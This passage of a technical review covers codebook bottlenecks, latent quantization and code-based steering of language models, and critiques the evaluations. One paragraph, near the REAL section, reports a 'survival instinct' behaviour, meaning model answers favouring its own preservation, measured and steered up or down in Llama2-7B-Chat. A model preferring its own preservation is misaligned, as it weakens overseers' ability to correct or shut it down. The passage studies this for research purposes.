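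Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, rule out near-duplicate directions by not learning the directions. Their parity bottleneck is the most similar recent method to a codebook bottleneck, with several winners from a long list at every layer. It isn't a codebook bottleneck in the strict sense, because each winner has a positive or negative strength.

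The network computes each direction from its position in the list. It converts the position to binary and, for each of the direction's d entries, counts the ones in a subset of the digits fixed for that entry. The entry is +1/√d if the count is even and −1/√d if it is odd. For example, position 5 is 101 in binary, so an entry that uses the first and last digits has a count of two and is positive. With well-chosen subsets, the dot product of any two directions is at most 2/√d + 1/d in absolute value. For d = 1,024 this is about 0.06, low enough for Makhzani and Frey's condition to hold for up to seven equally strong winners under a plain ranking.

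The list also includes d directions that each consist of a single neuron. The layer scores these first, then scores only a limited set of other directions linked to each winner. This takes much less computation than scoring the whole list. In early versions, up to 90% of the directions died during training. Mack and colleagues fixed this by comparing each score with that direction's running average and spread, which lets a rare feature win without forcing all features to be equally common.

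The bottleneck sits before each feedforward block and supplies its entire input, so the block can't use anything missing from the list of winners. The attention heads still read the continuous residual stream. Bottlenecks before the attention heads gave a similar loss, but the results were harder to interpret.

These models can reach the same loss as ordinary ones, but training them costs much more:

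| | 1.3 billion parameters | About 200 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, parity model | 2.808 | 3.158 |
| Loss, ordinary model | 2.828 | 3.135 |
| Training tokens, parity model | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens, ordinary model | 3.0 billion | 2.13 billion |
| Extra time per token | 1.22 times | 1.47 times |

With both the extra tokens and the extra time per token counted, training takes about 8 times as long for the larger parity model and 14 times as long for the smaller one. A learned list of directions at every layer would have been even slower, at 3.15 times as long per token as the larger ordinary model. The ordinary models stopped training early so that their losses would match, so the table doesn't show how much higher a parity model's loss would be after the same amount of training.

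Mack and colleagues compared the parity features with those of SAEs trained on the ordinary models. The parity features did slightly better when a classifier could use only a few of them. They also showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general unit fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific unit already carries its information. For example, a unit for words starting with S might not activate on "short" because that word has its own unit. However, the parity features scored lower when a language model had to explain what each one responds to.

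In three simple tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to parity features than to SAE features. This is some evidence that the network relies on the parity features. But the parity models were trained on seven to nine times as much text, which could have affected their features even though the losses matched.

### Softer matches to the same codes

The strength of a match can be useful even if the codes themselves stay the same. A one-hot encoding gives the winning code a 1 and every other code a 0. A soft encoding gives each code a share that depends on how close it is. For example, the shares can be proportional to exp(−d²/0.5), where d² is the squared distance to the code. In the running example with the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7):

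| Activation vector | One-hot | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.38, 0.08, 0.54 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.13, 0.28, 0.60 |

Unlike the one-hot encoding, the soft encoding can distinguish the two vectors. Makhzani and Frey cite a 2008 study by Van Gemert and colleagues in which soft assignments to k-means codes gave better image classification than hard ones. They also cite Coates and Ng, who observed in 2011 that the best encoding for classification is often not the one used to learn the codes.

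Makhzani and Frey found a smaller effect of the same kind. After training with k winners, they got slightly better classification by letting more than k units stay active. Their best MNIST result came from training with k = 25 and then using the 75 units with the highest activations.

If a codebook bottleneck passes the shares to the later layers, those layers can recover information that the choice of code was supposed to remove, as happened when van den Oord and colleagues tried blending codes. A person then has to interpret the shares, 0.38 and 0.08, as well as the name of the winner.

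### Should a feature be a point or a direction?

Tamkin and colleagues prefer to treat features as points, because small strengths can carry hidden information and one direction can hold several features.

The worry about small strengths applies mainly to SAEs that use a penalty to keep strengths low, because the penalty doesn't limit how many units can be weakly active. A top-k rule allows at most k active units and sets the rest to exactly zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) credits Makhzani and Frey with using this rule instead of the penalty. The rule stops most units from carrying information through weak activations and keeps the winners' strengths, although one of the k winners could still be weak and important.

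There is better evidence for the worry that one direction can hold several features. In the parity models, Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative strengths of the same direction usually correspond to unrelated concepts, so they counted each direction as two features, one for each sign. This works because zero is a natural boundary. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network could also give low, medium and high strengths different meanings, though they did not observe this. That would be harder to handle because a reader would have to find the boundaries.

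One problem with codes is that a network might represent a feature with a combination of them. For example, codes 1 and 2 together could mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together could mean cars. Tamkin and colleagues reply that choosing codes by cosine similarity makes complicated combinations difficult, and that combinations of directions could hide features in the same way.

The first part of this reply seems too strong, because a network can produce the ambiguous combination in their example with only three codes in two dimensions. If code 1 is at 90 degrees, code 2 at 45 degrees and code 3 at 135 degrees, then with k = 2 an activation vector at 70 degrees selects codes 1 and 2, and one at 110 degrees selects codes 1 and 3. Separate codebooks make such combinations even easier, because the network selects a code from each one separately.

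A code can also stand for several features, as many did in Tamkin and colleagues' work. They suggest using larger codebooks or letting the number of active codes, k, increase for more complicated inputs, but they doubt that either would fully solve the problem.

Finally, each code is a fixed point, so it can't express how strongly a feature is present. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network could use different codes for mild and strong sentiment, or activate more sentiment codes, at the same token or nearby ones, when the sentiment is stronger. Both are possible, but both use up codes. If the network shows intensity by the number of active codes, a reader has to find all the codes for that feature and count the active ones. Tamkin and colleagues also argue that losing degree isn't serious because the codebook models perform well, but this is weak evidence because some of those models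 lost considerable accuracy on Wikipedia text.

### One small codebook for each property

With several codebooks, a network can represent each property, such as colour or shape, with its own discrete code. But it can also spread colour and shape over two codebooks in millions of other ways that preserve the same information. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) tried to make using one codebook per property easier to learn than the alternatives.

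Their encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and each number has its own codebook of ten learned values. The network replaces each number with the nearest value from its codebook:

zⱼ = the value v in codebook j with the smallest |aⱼ − v|

where aⱼ is the encoder's jth output. The possible outputs form a grid. In a small version with values of 0, 0.5 and 1 in each of two codebooks, moving the 1 in the first codebook to 0.95 moves three of the nine grid points together. In an ordinary codebook of nine vectors, each would move separately. Sharing values in this way should encourage the decoder to give each value one consistent meaning.

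They combined this with unusually strong weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero throughout training. They conjectured that the simplest mapping from the grid to the images is close to the one that produced the images. An arbitrary scheme, in which one code covers a red square and a blue circle, would need a more complicated decoder.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on four sets of images with known properties, such as object shape, camera height and wall colour. Their main measure is modularity, the extent to which each number in the list carries information about only one property. They express the information a number carries about each property as a share of that property's entropy, then divide the number's largest share by the sum of its shares. They average these ratios over all the numbers and rescale the result, so that 0 means every number has equal shares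 for all properties and 1 means every number carries information about only one. With two properties, a number with shares of 0.6 for colour and 0.2 for shape has a ratio of 0.75, which rescales to 0.5.

Explicitness measures how well a linear model can recover the properties from the whole list. The scores are averages over the four datasets:

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 |
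| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Latent quantization | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One codebook shared by all the numbers | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| No weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 |

All these autoencoders rebuilt the images almost perfectly, so the better separation didn't make the reconstructions less accurate. Modularity ranged from 0.61 on images of a real robot arm to 0.95 on the simplest dataset.

The VQ-VAE in this comparison also selects several codes for each image, all from a shared codebook of 512 vectors, so the results don't compare one winner with several. They suggest that having several winners isn't enough to separate the properties, and that separate codebooks and weight decay both help.

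Weight decay may matter more than latent quantization's grid. On one dataset, a VQ-VAE with strong weight decay had a modularity of 0.74, slightly above latent quantization's 0.71. Hsu and colleagues say the VQ-VAE comes close only because they scored it by which codes it chose, not by the 64 numbers in each code. But that scoring suits a person reading a codebook, who needs to know which code is active.

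Nobody has shown that this works for language. In the test images, the properties are independent, take a limited number of values and have almost no noise, which suits a grid of discrete values. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted the method to such benchmarks, and that they don't understand why it works as well as it does. Tamkin and colleagues also use several codebooks for Wikipedia text, each applied to a fixed slice of the activation vector, but nothing in their training encourages a slice to hold one property.

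Even on the images, the network spread some properties over several codebooks. These properties had up to 40 values, more than a codebook of ten codes can distinguish. A person has to read several codes together to recover one such property.

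## Can a model be steered by choosing its codes?

If a code stands for dragons, forcing it on should make a language model write about dragons. Tamkin and colleagues tested this idea by finding codes that were active on a concept, then forcing them on while the model generated text, regardless of which codes it would otherwise have chosen. This tests whether the codes affect the model's output, which precision doesn't measure. A code could be active at every mention of a dragon and still have no effect on what the model writes next.

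### Swapping a code or adding a vector

A common way to steer a model from the inside is to add a steering vector to its activations. Researchers often compute this vector as the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

While the model generates text, they replace the activation vector a with a + εv, where ε is the strength.

Suppose that in the running example, where a = (0.9, 0.5), the direction (0, 1) stands for dragons. Adding it as a steering vector with a strength of 0.5 gives (0.9, 1.0), and a strength of 5 gives (0.9, 5.5), which points almost entirely in the dragon direction. A codebook with k = 1 has no strength to adjust. Forcing the code (0, 1) changes the layer's output from (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 1), a vector that later layers also received in training whenever that code was chosen. The swap removes everything else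 the layer was passing on, whereas the steering vector leaves the first entry at 0.9.

Finding a good strength can take a lot of trial and error. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, varied it for inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that adds steering vectors to selected attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Without steering, the model Llama2-7B-Chat got 28.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. With ITI, it scored as follows:

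| Strength | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 34.5% | 35.2% | 32.1% | 26.1% | 21.9% |

At a strength of 20 or more, the model did worse than with no steering. Suitable strengths also differ between models. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which uses SAEs to change a model's output language, used a strength of 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, chosen after preliminary runs. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an article on steering a Llama model with SAE features, found that the best strength was about half the typical size of a layer's activations, but that the range of acceptable values was narrow. It also found that setting a feature to a fixed value, which is similar to forcing a code on, worked better than adding to the feature.

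Tamkin and colleagues argue that users don't have to search for how strongly to apply a code, because its length is fixed. The passages where a code is active can also help users choose which sites to change.

### Changing the state of a known machine

The clearest test uses the TokFSM model with k = 1 and codebooks on both the attention heads and the feedforward blocks. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with one normally active for a different state, then recomputed the rest of the network. If the codes control the prediction, the model should predict the successors of the new state.

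They compared the predictions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = (P + Q)/2

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the digits 1 and 2 are equally likely after the original state, and 2 and 3 are equally likely after the target state. The divergence between these distributions is 0.5. If a swap changes the model's probabilities to 5% for 1, 50% for 2 and 45% for 3, the divergence from the target drops to 0.026. Tamkin and colleagues divide by the divergence before the swap, so this swap would score about 0.05, while leaving the model unchanged would score 1. An intervention can therefore get a low score even if the model still gives some probability to digits that the target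 state doesn't allow.

The results are averages over 500 random state transitions. Replacing the codes in the feedforward layers moved the next-token distribution almost entirely to that of the target state. The effect was strongest for codes that represent a state together with the digit after it. Replacing the code in a single feedforward layer, or the codes in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect.

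The residual stream helps explain why replacing one state code isn't enough to change the state. The last three feedforward layers all have state codes, and each layer adds its own to the stream. If researchers replace one, the other layers can still add codes for the original state. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the network stores the state mainly across several feedforward layers. Later layers may instead recompute the original state from the digits, which are still in the stream. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case, changing the state requires replacing several codes.

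When researchers replace all the feedforward state codes, the original digits remain in the stream but have little influence on the prediction. This is strong evidence that the network uses the codes. Tamkin and colleagues compare the method to an interchange intervention, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a network into another. With a codebook, researchers don't need to choose a run to copy from, because each code is the same vector whenever it is active.

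### Steering towards a topic

For ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues used the models with k = 8 and codebooks on the attention heads. They selected codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some passage, since such a code may represent the passage's topic. They then read other passages where these codes were active and kept the codes that often matched the same topic. During generation, they forced the chosen codes on at every token, including those in the prompt.

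They tried two versions. In the "one code" version, the topic code replaces the least similar of the eight winners in its codebook. In the "all codes" version, eight copies of the topic code replace all eight winners. The table gives the share of generated texts that mention the topic:

| Model | Topic | No steering | One code | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
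| WikiText | Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| WikiText | Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| WikiText | Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |
| TinyStories | Dragon | 2.5% | 65.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Slide | 2.5% | 95.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Friend | 42.5% | 75.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Flower | 0.0% | 90.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Fire | 2.5% | 100.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Baby | 0.0% | 90.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Princess | 40.0% | 87.5% | – |

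Mentions increased for every topic. The topic often appeared only many words into the text, where it fitted, even though its codes had been active from the start. The codes therefore seem to influence the subject of the text without simply forcing a particular next word. According to the abstract of the 2024 conference version by Tamkin and colleagues, codes can also steer the gender of pronouns.

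Despite the name "one code", this change can replace several winners in a head, because each code the head has for the topic replaces one. The 18 video game codes are in only four heads, so on average they replace 4.5 of the eight winners in each. The 17 song codes are spread over 11 heads and replace about 1.5 winners in each. Mentions rose by 52.5 percentage points for video games but only 12.5 for songs. This hints that replacing more codes per head has a stronger effect, but there were only four topics.

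The football codes are in only eight of the model's 384 heads (2%), and changing those heads was enough to bring football into 95% of the texts.

Replacing all eight codes with copies of one also changes the strength of the head's output. Suppose the eight original winners each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Their sum has length √8, or about 2.8, while eight copies of the topic's code sum to length 8, so the output is almost three times as long and points entirely in the topic's direction. The difference is smaller if the original winners resemble one another. The eight winners are always different codes in training, so later layers have never received eight copies of the same one.

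When k is above 1, a user therefore still has to decide how strongly to steer. They choose from a few whole numbers of codes instead of a continuous range of strengths, but for football that choice makes the difference between 47.5% and 95%.

### What the word counts can show

Tamkin and colleagues searched each text for a few words to decide if it mentioned a topic. For football, these were "football", "soccer", "goal", "stadium", "fifa", "player", "trophy" and "league". For video games, the only word was "game". A report on a football game would therefore count as mentioning video games, and a war history that refers to an army's goal would count as mentioning football.

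The words for the princess topic were "prince", "crown", "king" and "castle". If the search matches parts of words, as it would have to for "prince" to find "princess", "king" also matches "looking" and "talking". This could partly explain why 40% of the unsteered stories counted as mentioning the topic.

A text can also mention a topic without being about it. In one story steered towards the topic of fire, a boy with a new toy feels like a fireman, and then his mother makes soup and gives him medicine. The story counts as a success because it contains the word "fire".

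Tamkin and colleagues don't state how many texts they generated. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 texts per condition. If so, the number of texts mentioning football rose from 3 to 19 with one code and to 38 with all codes, far more than chance would explain. With one code, the count rose only from 8 to 13 for songs and from 11 to 17 for films, which could easily be due to chance.

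The rates also don't measure writing quality. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steered children's stories as often incoherent, although the topics mostly appear in grammatical sentences. In one story steered towards slides, the main character is a cake that wants to escape and explore the world. The unsteered example is a sensible story about buying apples, but one example can't show how much of the incoherence comes from steering. Measuring that would have required scoring both sets of stories for coherence.

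Another weakness is that Tamkin and colleagues chose codes by the passages that activated them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, point out that the inputs that activate an SAE feature don't fully describe its effect on the output. The same could be true of codes. In the "one code" version, Tamkin and colleagues forced 8 to 18 codes for each topic, so the results don't show which codes changed the text. Some may have contributed nothing, and codes with a stronger effect may have failed the selection test.

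### Using codes to find where to steer

Zhan and colleagues' method, REAL, uses codes to identify the attention heads worth steering. It then steers those heads with ordinary vectors, and the language model itself never uses the codes.

REAL trains a separate autoencoder for each head on the activation vectors at the last token of true and false answers. The encoder compresses each vector and cuts it into eight slices, and REAL assigns each slice the nearest of 32 codes in a shared codebook. The vector becomes a sequence of eight codes, which can carry at most 40 bits. An extra loss term pulls together the encodings of answers with the same label and separates those with different labels.

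Two small networks then learn the probabilities of code sequences, one from true answers and the other from false ones. REAL scores a new answer by comparing the two:

r = log p_true(codes) − log p_false(codes)

The relevance of a head is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher r than a randomly chosen false one. A head whose codes carry no information about truth would score 0.5. For the comparison with ITI, Zhan and colleagues steer the 48 most relevant heads and use larger strengths for heads with higher relevance. These are the shares of correct answers on TruthfulQA:

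| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL with ITI's kind of vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

Zhan and colleagues report that REAL achieved an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI, with a maximum of 81.5%. The maximum comes from the last row, where ITI made the model much worse. Compared with no steering, REAL improved that model by 4.2 percentage points, or about 10%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that ITI fails on some newer models because of how their attention heads share computations.

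REAL adds much less to LoFiT, a method that learns its steering vectors by fine-tuning. On Llama2-7B-Chat, LoFiT scored 59.6% with its own choice of heads and 60.9% with REAL's. ITI-style vectors reached only 37.0% with REAL's heads, so how the vectors are made seems to matter much more here than how the heads are chosen.

The codes may not be responsible for the better choice of heads, either. ITI ranks heads with a linear classifier, while REAL has a nonlinear encoder as well as a codebook, so a nonlinear classifier without a codebook might find equally good heads. REAL's codebook also collapsed when Zhan and colleagues used one slice instead of eight on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which left a single code for each activation vector.

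They also ranked whole layers for several other behaviours, including "survival instinct", a tendency to choose answers that favour the model's own preservation. Steering Llama2-7B-Chat against this behaviour lowered the average probability of such answers from 0.534 to 0.322 in the five highest-ranked layers and to 0.355 in the five lowest-ranked, so the ranking made little difference. The ranking mattered more when steering towards the behaviour, which raised the probability to 0.618 in the top layers but lowered it to 0.490 in the bottom ones.

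### Changing a sentence through its codes

Codes give more direct control in a text autoencoder, because the decoder rebuilds the sentence from them. Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (*Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, 2024) put a codebook of 10,000 codes between the encoder and decoder of T5, a language model that turns one text into another. Each token gets one code, and the decoder reads these codes through attention. A person can therefore try to change one part of a sentence by changing the codes for its tokens.

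On short scientific explanations, the rebuilt sentences scored up to 0.82 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match in wording, with a maximum of 1. The best version of Optimus, which compresses a sentence into a single continuous vector, scored 0.68. But one word can have several codes. "Not" was spread over two codes, "animal" over three or four, depending on its role in the sentence, and the verb "is" over 24, so a person who wanted to insert "is" would have to choose among 24 codes.

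Zhang and colleagues also tried to move gradually from one sentence to another. At each step, the method chooses the code z for each token that minimizes

(1 − t)‖p − z‖ + t‖q − z‖

where p is the code from the previous step, q is the code in the target sentence, and t rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measure smoothness by dividing the distance in meaning between the first and last sentences by the total distance covered along the way. They report smoother paths than earlier models gave, and they interpret a score of 1 as ideal.

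This measure can't show that control is gradual, because a path that stays at the first sentence and then jumps to the last also scores 1. The formula as printed produces this kind of jump. By the triangle inequality, the sum is smallest at p when t is below 0.5 and at q when t is above 0.5, so every token keeps its old code until halfway and then switches. Squaring the distances would allow codes in between to be chosen.

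Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), returns to this autoencoder and gives examples of substituting verbs and other parts of a sentence. This is closer to editing than to the topic steering of Tamkin and colleagues, because the autoencoder's codes describe a sentence the encoder has already read, whereas a topic code influences text the model hasn't yet written.

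### How codes compare with other ways of steering

Tamkin and colleagues report no comparison with steering vectors, so their claim that codes are easier to use remains untested. A brief search in October 2026 found no later study that compares code-based steering with steering vectors, SAEs or prompting. The steering benchmark *AxBench* (2025) covers prompting, fine-tuning, SAEs and supervised ways of learning directions, but doesn't appear to include codebooks.

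Prompting may be the hardest of these to beat. It often steers instruction-following models much better than SAEs do, partly because developers trained those models to follow instructions. The codebook models had no such training, but a user could still steer one toward a children's story about a dragon by writing an opening sentence that mentions one.

A fair comparison would also have to include the performance lost by adding codebooks. A steering vector can be added to the original model, while the WikiText model with k = 8 is 3.8 percentage points less accurate before any steering. To make the comparison for football, researchers could add steering vectors to the same eight heads of the fine-tuned model without codebooks, try several strengths, and compare the topic and quality of the resulting texts.
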